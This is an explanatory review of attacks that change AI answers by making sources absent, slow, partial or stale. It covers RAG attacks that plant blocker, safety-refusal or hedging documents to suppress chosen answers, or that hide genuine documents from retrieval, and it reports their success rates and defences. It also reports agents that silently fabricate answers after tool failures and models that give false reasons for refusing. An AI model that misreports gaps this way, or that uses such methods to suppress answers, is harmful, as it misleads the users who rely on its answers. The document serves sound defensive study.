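# Attacks that change AI answers by cutting off, slowing or ageing the information behind them

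## How can an attacker change an AI system's answer without giving it false information?

Many AI systems look things up before they answer. A chatbot searches the web, a company's assistant reads internal documents, and an agent (a language model that works in steps and calls software tools to complete a task) queries databases and other services. These sources give the model newer or more specialised facts than its training data, but the answer then depends on whether those facts arrive. An attacker can make a source unavailable, slow it down, cut its content short or cause the system to receive an old copy. The system will often answer from whatever is left, and that answer can be wrong even though every document behind it is genuine.

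An attacker can deliberately create gaps in the information an AI system relies on, without touching the model or planting false text. Ordinary outages and software faults create the same gaps, and much of the evidence comes from such faults or from tests that imitate them. Fault tests show how a system behaves once information is missing, but not how easily an attacker could make the right piece of information go missing at the right moment.

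### One question, step by step

Suppose a pharmacist asks an agent whether the manufacturer has recalled a batch of blood-pressure tablets. The agent can query a regulator's recall database, search the web and open pages. The model that writes the reply is only one part of this system, and any part can fail. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on threats and defences, defines a system built on a large language model (LLM) as a set of software components. Besides the model, these can include user interfaces, databases and modules that process input and output.

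The agent may start with a web search. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation describes this step for its Claude models. Searching gives Claude access to information from after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. In newer versions, Claude can also write code to filter the results before they enter the context, which is all the text a model uses when it answers. According to Anthropic, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and failed searches count against any limit the developer has set. The reply to the pharmacist may therefore rest on a handful of results. If the most relevant page is missing, the search will usually still return results, because other pages move up in the ranking.

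The same thing happens in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design in which a language model answers from documents that the system fetches for the question. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, describe it in two stages. A retriever R scores every document in a collection D for its similarity to the question q and returns the k best matches, a set written R(q, D). The language model F then produces the answer y from the question, that set and the developer's instructions P:

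y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Suppose k is five and the recall notice is the best match. If someone removes the notice from D, the retriever still returns five documents, because the sixth-best match is now included, and nothing in the expression shows that the notice is missing. A document can also be lost long before anyone asks a question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process of producing an answer into six stages. Two of them, the external sources and the indexing of their content, come before retrieval, and a document lost at either stage is missing from all the later ones.

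Next the agent fetches a page in full. Claude can open only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier searches and fetches returned. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation says this restriction protects against data leaks. But if the search misses the regulator's page, the agent cannot open it until the pharmacist pastes in the address or another result links to it. When a page fails to load, the system uses a substitute, called a fallback, which may be the short extract in the search results, a stored copy or a different page.

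The agent also sends a query to the recall database, perhaps through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. If no response arrives, the surrounding software may retry, switch to another tool or pass an error message to the model. It may also shorten a very long response. The model works only with the text that reaches its context, not with the database itself.

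When a model's context has a gap, the model can abstain (decline to answer) or fall back on parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. The developer's instructions strongly influence which it does. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) illustrates this with comparison runs that contained no false text. With no documents, a model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly from memory, about six points better than with the passages its retriever normally supplied. With three true but off-topic passages and an instruction to answer only from the context, it abstained in all 147 runs. The two conditions do not match exactly, because the runs without documents had to use a different instruction. The questions were also about well-known people and things, which makes them easier to answer from memory. A question about a recall that the regulator announced last week would be much harder, since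 the model may have no memory of it.

### An availability failure with an integrity aim

Computer security has long distinguished availability from integrity. Availability means that people and programs can reach and use a system or its data when they need to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *availability* glossary entry defines it as "timely and reliable access to and use of information". Integrity means that data and outputs are correct and that nobody has improperly changed them. The Open Source Security Foundation's *CIA Triad* entry also treats the improper destruction of information as a breach of integrity. An intruder who deletes a recall notice therefore breaches both properties, while one who blocks the connection to an intact database breaches only the availability of the data.

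An attacker can make an AI system give a wrong answer by making a source hard to reach, while the system itself keeps running. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's access to a system's outputs or functions, while an integrity violation makes the system perform incorrectly and produce output that serves the attacker. Under that scheme, stalling a drug recall database so that a pharmacist keeps dispensing a dangerous batch would count as an integrity violation, even though the attacker only interfered with a connection. The taxonomy also leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity, so an attack that begins in the network and ends in a wrong answer does not fit neatly into either field.

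In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in front of the model, and in the indirect form writes them into a web page or document that the system will later read. Document poisoning adds or alters documents so that the retriever picks up misleading ones. Both methods leave text that a filter can examine. Withholding information leaves no such text, but it gives the attacker less control, because they have to accept whatever the fallback produces instead of planting a document to aim for a particular claim.

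Some attacks use added text to cut a model off from information. NIST describes injected prompts that cause a system to hide certain sources, and others that tell a model it may not use its search function.

Ordinary denial of service makes a system, source or tool unusable or very slow, and the attacker's goal is the outage itself, which might stop a shop from selling or a hospital from opening its records. In the recall case, the outage is only a means of changing the answer, and it does most harm if the pharmacist never hears about it. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied the reverse, an attack in which added text causes a loss of availability. Injected documents led RAG systems to give fluent replies with no usable content.

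### Absent, slow, partial and stale

Information can degrade in four ways before it reaches the model. It can be absent, because the source is offline or the record is gone. It can be slow, arriving only after the system has stopped waiting. It can be partial, so that it looks valid but lacks some of the data. Or it can be stale, meaning it was once correct but no longer matches the source.

These conditions also occur without an attacker. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) covers similar faults in tools that carry out actions, such as a timeout after the server has begun the work, a check that reads an older state because an update is not yet visible, and an operation that only partly succeeds. *RITE* (2026) tests shopping agents against silent tool errors, including staleness.

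In the basic version of the pharmacist's case, the recall database times out and the agent answers from last year's product label. The regulator announced the recall on 2 June, and the pharmacist asks on 10 June. The label covers dosage and side effects, but even a current label would not mention a recall. The table shows how the answer to the same question can go wrong under each kind of degradation.

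| Kind | What the agent receives | Misleading answer | Honest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | An error, because the recall database is offline; then last year's label | "I found no recall for these tablets." | "I could not reach the recall database, so I do not know whether there is a recall. The label I found does not list recalls." |
| Slow | Nothing within the time limit; then last year's label | "The label shows no problem with this medicine, so there is no recall." | "The recall database did not respond in time. I have not been able to check. Please try again or ask the manufacturer before you dispense the tablets." |
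| Partial | The first 20 of 63 recall notices; the one for this batch is number 41 | "The recall database has no notice for this batch." | "I have read 20 of 63 notices. This batch is not among them, but it may be in the rest." |
| Stale | A copy of the database from 1 June | "There is no recall for this batch." | "A copy of the database from 1 June shows no recall. I could not check anything later." |

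Nothing that the agent read was false. The mistake lies in the move from "I saw no recall" to "there is no recall".

The last two rows are borderline cases of an attack that supplies no false information. Anyone who presents the 1 June copy as current misrepresents its date, and anyone who presents 20 notices as the complete list falsely implies that none are missing. A strict reader could call both tampering. But the notices themselves are authentic, so a check for forged or altered records would not flag them.

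The honest replies also depend on details the agent may never receive. It can report "20 of 63" only if the response includes the total, and give the copy's date only if the copy includes one.

### Loud and silent failure

A failure is loud if it produces a visible sign, such as an error message, and silent if it looks like success. The difference matters because, according to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), people or programs that rely on a system's output can recover from an honest report that data is unavailable, but not from a silent fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer that the system asserts as fact. In one of the paper's fault tests, a tool returned only half of the rows, and the agent gave total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000 dollars without indicating a problem. The true figure was 48,750 dollars.

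A missing or slow source usually causes a noticeable failure, such as a timeout, while partial or stale data usually arrives with no sign that anything is wrong. The software around the model can also hide a timeout by substituting an undated response from a cache (a store of earlier responses). The model then receives the earlier response with no sign that the request failed.

One part of a system can detect a failure that another part misses. Web services return a status code with each response, and 200 means success. According to the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, a failed search still produces a 200 response, with the error described inside it. A program that checks only the code, and not the contents, will record a success.

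Agents handle visible failures far better than hidden ones. In fault tests without an attacker, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and plausible wrong values as a problem in 58.8%. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) attributes fabrication largely to failures that are not indicated anywhere in the model's input.

An answer can get worse because relevant documents are missing from the context, which is called information starvation, or because someone has added harmful text to it, which is called context contamination. The pharmacist's agent is affected only by starvation, but a single injected document can cause both if it also pushes a useful document out of the k places available. Zhang and colleagues designed their measurements to separate the effect of the injected text from the effect of the information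 it displaced. Without that step, an experimenter cannot tell which of the two caused a poor answer.

### Far more work on added text than on removed text

Published AI security research has concentrated on attacks that contaminate the information a system uses. Xu and colleagues collected 135 works on the security of RAG systems, of which 64 mainly present attacks. In 42 of those 64, the attacker starts by inserting malicious content before retrieval. Another 16 extract private information, five manipulate the retrieval step, and one exploits text that the system has already retrieved. The survey also covers attacks on availability, which make a system refuse or fail to answer, but several of the availability attacks it lists also work by planting text. Xu and colleagues observe that availability "rarely appears as a first-class target" in benchmarks. Tran and colleagues classify attacks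 by whether they damage accuracy, fairness or privacy, mostly through injected documents. Their scheme has no category for removing a document.

These counts probably understate the research on missing information in general, because Xu and colleagues searched for works up to April 2026 with both a RAG term and a security term in the title or abstract. A study of how agents handle a database outage would usually have neither.

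A few works examine removal directly. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, includes attacks in which content that a person can see in an Office document never reaches the model. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests AI systems that investigate computer intrusions from activity records. In one experiment, the researchers removed the records that supported one selected action by the intruder. In a control version, they removed the same number of background records, roughly matched for time and size. This comparison can separate the effect of losing chosen evidence from the effect of having less evidence overall. The researchers then measured how well each system supported its findings about the intruder's other actions, for which the evidence remained. One model scored 3.1 percentage points higher after the targeted removal than after the control, and another scored 6.9 points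 lower, but the uncertainty ranges for both differences reached zero.

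## Where has withholding data misled automated systems before?

Missing or outdated data misled industrial controllers, software updaters, machine-learning classifiers and automated lending programs years before today's AI agents. The first three cases come from studies in which researchers analysed or simulated deliberate attacks. The lending case is a real event that began with a market crash, and people still disagree about whether anyone deliberately made it worse.

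### Industrial control: acting on the last reading

A chemical plant measures temperatures, pressures and flows with sensors, and a controller uses the readings to adjust valves. The controller repeatedly takes the latest stored value for every sensor, calculates a response and sends out commands. Each new reading overwrites the previous one. If no new reading arrives, the controller keeps using the old one.

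Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014), in *CPS*, studied what an attacker could do with this behaviour. Their attacker can watch a sensor's signal and block it, but cannot forge readings, for example because the sensor authenticates its messages. If the blocking starts at time t_a, the controller uses the following value for as long as the attack lasts:

X_attack(t) = X(t_a − 1)

When new readings are blocked, the controller keeps using the last one that got through. The attacker can choose when to start and how long to continue, but not the value itself. If the readings stop when the level in a water tank is slightly below its target, the controller keeps letting water in because the stored level never rises. Authenticating each message does not prevent this.

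Many plants lack the bandwidth to report every value continuously, so devices send a reading only when it has changed significantly. Silence from a sensor therefore often raises no alarm, even though it can mean either a steady process or a blocked signal. Krotofil and colleagues also describe tests at the Idaho National Laboratory and elsewhere in which equipment kept stale data indefinitely. The most common finding was that the system never reported a sensor as offline while its connection stayed open, even if no data came through, because the equipment checked the connection rather than the age of the reading.

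Because readings rise and fall, the attacker can't know whether a better moment to freeze one will come later. The paper treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, which involves deciding when to stop waiting and act. The classic example is an employer who interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. The researchers tried three decision rules, and the value the attacker froze fell short of the best one available by 14% to 37% on average. In about 38% of runs with the most accurate rule, the attacker never saw a value good enough to act on.

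The researchers ran the attacks on the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a real chemical plant, which control engineers use as a standard test. For each sensor, they measured how long the plant stayed within safe limits after the readings stopped. To find the worst case, they used hindsight to pick the most damaging moment, which no real attacker could do. Losing the reactor temperature reading left about 39 minutes before a shutdown, and losing the reactor level reading left about 2.4 hours. Reactor pressure has its own safety limit, yet losing that reading left more than eight hours. Losing the reading for one of the feed flows left about 22 hours, and only five attacks on that sensor caused a shutdown. For two other sensors, no attack made the plant unsafe.

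A plant's operators can use this ranking to decide where to spend money. A sensor needs protection in advance if attacking it would shut the plant down in 39 minutes, whereas 22 hours would give staff time to notice and respond. But the figures apply only to this plant model and control scheme. When the simulated plant ran steadily near its targets, an attack on the slowest feed flow could not cause a shutdown, and the times for three other sensors more than doubled. An attacker who doesn't know the plant's state will probably cause only a nuisance.

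The paper assumes that blocking a signal is easy to detect, so the attacker has to cause damage quickly. This assumption fits poorly with the tests in which stale data went unnoticed indefinitely. How long responders have depends on whether anything alerts them that the readings have stopped. A journal version, *Vulnerabilities of cyber-physical systems to stale data* (Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues, 2014), extends the model to commands that fail to reach valves and other equipment.

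### Software updates: genuine files that are out of date

Linux computers install and update software through a package manager. It downloads a list of available packages and then the packages themselves, often from a mirror, which is a copy of the official repository that an outside organisation may run. Many Linux distributors sign their files cryptographically so that a mirror cannot alter them. A signature shows who produced a file, but not whether a newer one exists. The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* page described signed packages in July 2008 as "essentially trusted forever".

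*A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers and found that an attacker who controlled a mirror or the connection could stop any of them from learning about new versions. The researchers also invented a company and an administrator, rented a server and applied for it to become an official mirror for five Linux distributions. All five accepted it, and thousands of computers contacted it, including military and government ones. The researchers did not serve outdated files, so the experiment tested how easily an attacker could gain control of a mirror, but not how well an attack from there would work.

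The study also shows that the risk depended on what the package manager did when a server was unavailable. Debian and Ubuntu published security fixes on a separate official server. If that server was down, the package manager skipped it and kept using the mirrors, which could then supply old versions. openSUSE got its package lists from a central service and stopped updating if that service failed. Its users got no updates during an outage, but a mirror could not present an old list as current.

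This research led to The Update Framework (TUF), a specification, begun in 2009, for secure software updates. The table lists three attacks from TUF's *Security* page, with an example of each and TUF's defence against it. The "client" is the updating program on the user's computer.

| Attack | What the client receives | Example | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The same files it has already seen | Version 5 is out, but every check returns version 4 | Signed lists expire |
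| Rollback | Files older than those it has already seen | The client knows of version 4 and receives version 3, which has a known flaw | The client rejects lower version numbers |
| Mix-and-match | Genuine files that were never in the repository together | Version 5 of a program arrives with version 2 of a library it needs | A signed snapshot records which versions belong together |

Files that expire must be re-signed often, but the most important signing keys are safest offline. The Update Framework therefore has an automated process re-sign a small timestamp file at short intervals. If the file has expired, the client stops the update and reports a possible freeze attack. The timestamp file also contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the snapshot file, so a mirror cannot combine a fresh timestamp with an old snapshot.

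To guard against deletion, the client also rejects any new snapshot that omits a package list included in the previous one. A similar rule for drug recall notices would expose the removal of a notice listed in the client's previous snapshot.

None of this guarantees that the update arrives, because an attacker who controls the connection can always block it. The framework aims to let a client recognise "that updates may exist that they haven't been able to obtain", so that the failure doesn't go unnoticed. The specification leaves the response to the software that uses the framework.

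The protection also has gaps. If a timestamp is valid for one day, an attacker can hide an update for up to a day. The rollback rule does not protect a newly installed client that has never seen version 4, because it cannot tell that version 3 is old. That client has to rely on expiry. Shorter validity periods narrow both gaps, but they also mean that if the signing process breaks down, clients will soon report an attack that is not happening. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from Sigstore, a project that provides tools for signing software, calls the regular re-signing that expiry requires "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and describes the threat it addresses as fairly narrow.

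The distributor could also check its mirrors centrally. According to the University of Arizona page, such checks find only honest mirrors that have fallen behind, because a malicious mirror can send current files to the checker and old ones to everyone else. The check has to run on the computer that will use the data.

### Machine learning: leaving out training examples

Removing data can also change what a model learns. In most data-poisoning attacks, the attacker adds or alters training examples. Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021), in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, tested an attack that only removes them. The attacker starts with a training set S, takes out at most k examples and leaves a smaller set S′. Everything in S′ is genuine and correctly labelled. The attack succeeds if a model trained on S′ gives one chosen test item the wrong label that the attacker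 wants. Overall accuracy must stay almost the same:

|Ac(g) − Ac(g′)| < α

Here g is the model trained on the full set, g′ is the model trained on the reduced set, Ac is accuracy and α is a small tolerance. The attack works because a classifier places the boundary between two categories according to the examples on either side. Removing some examples near the boundary shifts it, which can put a nearby item in the wrong category.

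In one experiment, researchers removed 20 of the 400 images of two handwritten digits used to train their models. When the attacker knew exactly how the victim's neural network was set up, the attack succeeded in every trial on the digits and in 80% of trials on a network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Without that exact knowledge, the method that had always worked on the digits succeeded in only 27% of trials, although a simpler one reached 45%. On photographs in ten categories, success ranged from 14% to 25%, depending on the network.

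Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who monitors only that figure would see nothing wrong. A filter for suspicious training data would not help either. Barash and colleagues point out that a defender who knows how large the dataset should be may detect the omission. A list of its expected contents would be better still, if it was made before the attacker removed anything.

These models and datasets were small, and the attacker removed 5% of the digit images, so the results give little indication of how the attack would work on the enormous text collections used to train language models. A system that answers from five retrieved documents depends on far fewer items, but it does not learn from them in the same way, so the success rates do not apply to it either.

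A later paper, *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023), uses the same calculation without an attacker. It searches for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a particular prediction. If that set is small, the prediction depends on very little evidence.

Researchers have also studied attacks on machine unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, for instance after a deletion request. In *Unlearn and Burn* (2024), malicious deletion requests severely damaged a model's accuracy. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), a request to delete clean data activated a hidden behaviour that the attacker had planted during training. Neither attack relies on omission alone, since the first uses specially made requests and the second needs poisoned training data.

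### Finance: a price feed that fell behind

The Maker lending system runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) that can also run programs. In 2020, borrowers locked up ether, Ethereum's currency, and received Dai, a token meant to stay worth one US dollar. If the value of the ether fell below 150% of the loan, the system could seize the ether and auction it.

Programs on a blockchain cannot look up market prices, so they rely on a feed called an oracle. *SigVM* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2021) explains that Maker delayed each new price by an hour so that an emergency committee could step in if it was wrong. The oracle also delivered prices through ordinary Ethereum transactions, which competed with everyone else's for space.

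On 12 March 2020, cryptocurrency prices collapsed and a rush of transactions overloaded Ethereum. A timeline from DeFi Saver, a service that manages loans automatically, shows that at noon Maker's price feed scheduled an ether price of $166 to take effect an hour later. Ether was already trading below $140 on most exchanges. The next update, at 2.12 pm, scheduled a price of $136, again with an hour's delay. By that timeline, Maker used the $166 price for a little over two hours. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* reports that the real price was around $130 while the feed still showed $166.

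The delay gave some borrowers extra time to add collateral before the lower price took effect, but it disabled a safeguard for others. DeFi Saver's program repaid part of a customer's loan when the collateral ratio fell below a minimum, typically 170% to 175%, but it could read only the price in force. When the price dropped from $166 to $136 in one step, a loan at 170% fell to 170 × 136/166, or about 139%, which was below Maker's 150% limit, before the program could act. Of the 280 loans the program managed, 80 faced this drop. Staff repaid some of the debt by hand, and the company estimates that about 20 of the loans ended in liquidation.

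The auctions failed differently, because bids also had to cross the overloaded network and the auction program could not distinguish a lack of interest from a stuck bid. It awarded the collateral to the latest bidder if no higher bid arrived within ten minutes, so some bidders offered nothing and won. Blocknative's *Evidence of Mempool Manipulation on Black Thursday* counts 1,462 such wins in 3,994 auctions and puts borrowers' losses from them at $8.32 million. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts 4,447 auctions in total and says the zero bids left the system about 5.4 million Dai short.

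It is hard to say how much of the damage came from old prices. Zhao and colleagues link losses of about $4.5 million to the event and emphasize the stale price feed, including cases where collateral went to auction after the market price had recovered. MakerDAO attributes the system's shortfall to the auctions.

Accounts also differ on whether anyone caused the congestion on purpose. Zhao and colleagues name the market crash and the overloaded network as the root cause, and say the way Maker passed on prices made the delay worse. *While Stability Lasts* (2020) likewise blames a shortage of buyers, which the congestion made worse. Three weeks after the crash, MakerDAO said there was too little evidence to confirm or rule out an attack.

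Blocknative, which sells monitoring of pending Ethereum transactions, argues that the liquidations were "an engineered event". It found automated accounts that sent large numbers of transactions apparently never meant to go through. But the company calls its findings "in-process", does not identify the senders and acknowledges that a known trading tactic might explain some of the pattern, so deliberate congestion remains possible but unproven.

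The zero bids are better evidence of intent. Glassnode attributes them to a few bidders who took advantage of the delay. They did not need to cause the congestion to profit from it, and an attacker could likewise wait for an ordinary outage and exploit it.

Maker later extended the auction period from ten minutes to six hours, which gave delayed bids more time to arrive. Zhao and colleagues propose a lock that stops ordinary transactions with the lending program while a new price is waiting to be processed, which keeps the program from acting on the outdated price. However, the lock starts only when the new price reaches the blockchain, so it would not help if the price report got stuck on the way.

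Newer feeds can be much faster, but they still fall behind. *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) compares prices from the Pyth feed with those on a large exchange over about 57 days. The feed's median delay was two seconds and its longest was 213 seconds, with 21.4% of observations at least five seconds old. Older prices tended to differ more from the exchange's. In seven episodes, the prices of all three currencies in the data became unusually old at the same time, so a second price from the same feed would have been a poor backup.

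### Conditions the cases share

In the plant, the package managers and the lending system, a program silently reused old data without checking whether it was still current. Either the data had no expiry date or the program did not enforce one. The training attack fits this pattern only partly, because it involves no old copy. In that case, nothing checked that the data was complete before training began.

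Stopping whenever data is late can also cause harm, which helps explain why designers let systems reuse old data. A computer can usually wait a day for an update, but a chemical plant cannot shut down every time a reading fails to arrive. A lending system that stops selling collateral in a crash may be left with loans that nobody will repay. An expiry date is therefore useful only if designers have also decided what the system should do when data expires.

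## How have researchers made retrieval systems fail on chosen questions?

An attacker can make a retrieval system fail on one chosen question while it works normally on all others, because each answer depends on only a few documents. Researchers have published attacks that add a document to make the system refuse, add one to make the answer vague, or alter an existing document so that searches no longer find it. All the results below come from laboratory tests of deliberate attacks, not from faults or from incidents on live services.

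### How documents compete for a place in the context

Most modern retrievers compare meanings rather than exact words. An embedding model, E, turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers), and texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The system calculates the vectors of all its documents in advance. When a question q arrives, it calculates one more and scores each document d by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, often using the cosine of the angle between them:

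score(q, d) = cos(E(q), E(d))

The k documents with the highest scores go into the context. In most of the tests below, k was five. The amount of text a model can process at once limits k. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) found that seven documents were sometimes too long for the small models they tested. Some systems add a keyword search or a reranker, which is a second model that rescores the best candidates.

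Suppose that for the pharmacist's question the recall notice scores 0.82 and the next five documents score 0.78, 0.74, 0.73, 0.71 and 0.70. If the model receives only the top five, the document at 0.70 is left out. An attacker can change this selection without deleting anything. Adding a document that scores 0.80 pushes out the one at 0.71, and the new text may also change how the model treats the four genuine documents that remain. Editing the recall notice so that its score falls to 0.69 removes it from the context, and the document at 0.70 takes the free place.

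### One added document, one refused question

Shafran and colleagues studied an attacker, such as a business owner with bad reviews or a person with a criminal record, who wants to suppress particular answers. The attacker can add one document to the system's collection and keep editing it, as people can on wikis and many forums, but cannot change anyone else's documents. They can ask the system questions and read the replies. They know the exact wording of the question they want to block, but not which models the system uses.

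The researchers call the added document a blocker. It must rank high enough for the retriever to select it and then lead the model to decline to answer. They compared blockers that contained a plain instruction, blockers written by another language model, and blockers produced by an automated search that relied only on the system's replies. The search, their main contribution, blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions that the system had answered before the attack, depending on the setting and on which of six small open models was used. The retriever selected the blocker for its intended question more than 97% of the time and never for the other questions, so someone who asked about anything else would have noticed nothing.

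These blockers were much less effective against models they were not written for. Against eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they blocked between 0% and 13% of questions. In a small trial aimed directly at three commercial models, the search blocked between one and three of ten questions.

When a model refuses to answer, the reason it gives can be false. In one example, a user asked how many seasons of the series *Goliath* were on Amazon. The system had answered this before the attack, but afterwards it replied that its context contained no information about the number of seasons. If the pharmacist's agent gave that kind of reply while the recall notice was in its context, the reply would be false. Shafran and colleagues also checked whether the refusals occurred because the blocker had displaced a useful document. They concluded that the blocker's content caused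 the refusals.

Several defences helped. The most clearly effective was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. The blockers from the automated search read like gibberish and had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. Rewording the user's question before the search cut the share of blocked questions to between 2% and 16%. But even without an attacker, in 5% to 14% of cases rewording stopped the system from giving an answer it would otherwise have given. One question about the Hindu festival of Holi was reworded in Hindi, and the model then took it to be about Passover.

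Other defences gave mixed results. Retrieving ten documents instead of three cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 26% on one model, but only from 60% to 51% on another. The researchers also tested SecAlign and StruQ, which train a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. SecAlign cut the success rate of the searched blockers from 25–60% to 5–20%, but StruQ raised it in eight of nine comparisons. The tests of these two methods used only 20 questions, so their figures are rough.

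### Refusals that exploit safety training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and an attacker can exploit this training to make a model refuse harmless questions. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, added texts to the searched collection containing requests that a safety-trained model should refuse. When the retriever selected such a text, the model often refused the user's question as well. The attacker must be able to add text to the collection but does not need to query the model. If the attacker also knows which retriever the system uses, one text can target several questions. On one dataset, 785 texts reached the search results for 3,724 questions.

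With GPT-4, the attack blocked 79% of questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. On two other datasets it blocked about 25%. Suo and colleagues left out of their count the 43% of HotpotQA questions that the system failed to answer even without an attack. Users of a system that often gives up would have little reason to find one more refusal suspicious.

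A perplexity filter exposed these texts too, because they joined unrelated passages. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, since every added text was slightly different. Rewording the question and retrieving more documents also failed, and in some tests the attack became more successful.

Newer models resist this attack far better. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested earlier attacks on nine models, including GPT-5.2, and compared them with an attack of their own. They ran each test with and without a filter that scans newly uploaded documents for injected instructions. The table shows the lowest and highest share of questions that GPT-5.2 declined to answer across three datasets.

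| Attack | No filter | With the upload filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blockers of the kind Shafran and colleagues developed | 19.5–25.2% | 4.6–6.5% |
| Dangerous requests, as in Suo and colleagues | 2.0–5.6% | 0–3.1% |
| An instruction to refuse, presented as a safety warning | 8.5–87.7% | 0–1.3% |
| The new attack by Li, Wang and colleagues | 68.5–94.5% | 67.8–76.0% |

The new attack uses a document that presents the subject of a harmless question as dangerous, discriminatory or legally restricted, so the model refuses to answer under its own safety rules. Because the document gives the model no instructions, an instruction filter has little to detect. The attacker adds one document for each question and prepares the text on other models, without contacting the target system.

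Documents prepared this way with a small Llama model led GPT-5.2 to decline 83% of questions on one dataset, whereas Shafran's blockers had barely worked on models they weren't prepared on. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to similar safety training across developers. Models from different companies learn to refuse much the same kinds of request, so a text that makes one model cautious is likely to affect others.

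The refusals also largely persisted when the researchers put every document known to contain the answer into the context, so better retrieval would not necessarily bring back the pharmacist's answer. Adding keyword search or a reranker did not reliably keep the attacker's document out either. A separate check at upload for implausible content let 96% of the documents through.

One weakness of the study is that GPT-5.2 wrote the attack documents, judged which replies were refusals and was one of the targets. This overlap is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because people checked the judgements and the attack also worked on models from other companies. The test used 200 questions from each dataset and did not include any models released in late 2026.

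### Fluent answers that say little

Zhang and colleagues tried to cause what they call a soft failure, a fluent, on-topic reply that avoids committing to the fact the user asked for. A refusal would at least tell the user that something is missing. They scored replies from 1 to 5 for usefulness, counting scores below 2 as refusals and scores from 2 to 3.5 as soft failures. They tested only questions for which the system scored at least 4 without an attack.

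The attacker again adds one document and can query the system. The document might say that reliable sources disagree, or that the answer depends on details the user has not given. Models trained to be careful respond to such text by hedging. On three older open models, 80% to 98% of replies became soft failures, while at most 15% became refusals. On newer small models, the soft failure rate varied more widely, from 41% to 100%. Documents prepared on one open model also produced soft failures in 67% of replies from GPT-4.1 mini, 71% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

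These rates depend on the grader. GPT-4.1 mini both guided the search for effective documents and graded the results, so the search may have favoured documents that led to replies this particular model would mark down. When the larger GPT-4.1 graded one set of replies, the soft-failure rate was 81% rather than 91%. Four graduate students who scored a sample by hand gave rates close to the automatic ones.

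For questions about missing information, the study is most useful for how it separates context contamination from information starvation. Zhang and colleagues did this by giving the attacked system one extra place in its context. The table shows what each arrangement can measure, and its last row is a comparison that would complete the set.

| Places and attack | Documents in the context | Possible cause of a worse answer |
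|---|---|---|
| Five places, no attack | Five legitimate documents | None (this is the baseline) |
| Five places, attack | The added document and four legitimate ones | Contamination, starvation or both |
| Six places, attack | The added document and all five legitimate ones | Contamination |
| Four places, no attack | Four legitimate documents | Starvation |

With six places, the model has everything it had in the baseline plus the attacker's text, so if the answer gets worse, the added text is responsible. Because this design removes no documents, the high success rates don't measure how a model behaves when one is missing. They may also understate the harm in an ordinary system, where the attacker's document would push out a useful one.

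Most soft failures are lost answers, but the line between a lost answer and a wrong one is less clear than with refusals. In one example, a user asked where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. Without the attack, the system correctly named Bass Lake in California. With the attack, it replied that some references gave Bass Lake while others gave Huntington Lake or Lake Arrowhead, and it advised the user to consult several sources. A user who picked either of the other two lakes would have a wrong answer. The paper's excerpts from the added document mention conflicting records but neither of those lakes, so the model may have supplied the names itself. The document also cited a non-existent standards body, so this attack does rely on false information.

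Perplexity filters, which remove odd-looking text, do poorly because an ordinary language model writes the added documents. On general-knowledge questions, the filter did little better than chance. On financial questions, the attacker's documents read more smoothly than the genuine ones, so the filter would have removed genuine documents first. Rewording the question and retrieving more documents also had little effect.

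Zhang and colleagues also tried defences that examine the meaning of an answer. Checking citations reduced soft failures only from 91% to 86% on one dataset, since a vague answer can accurately cite the document that made it vague. Chain-of-Verification, in which a model checks its draft by generating and answering further questions, reduced the rate to 62%. Self-RAG, which uses a model trained to assess the passages it retrieves, reduced it to 67%. Some of that improvement came from replacing vague answers with refusals, which rose from zero to 24% on the financial questions. Users might still prefer refusals, because they are easier to recognise as failures.

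### Documents that searches stop finding

The attacks so far add a document and leave the genuine ones unchanged. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to make a genuine document disappear from search results by adding a few words to it. Their attacker has no more access than a Wikipedia contributor or someone who comments on a forum thread, and does not know which retriever will process the page, what other documents are in the collection or what users will ask. The added words are meant to shift the document's vector away from those of other documents on the same subject, so that it scores lower for any relevant question.

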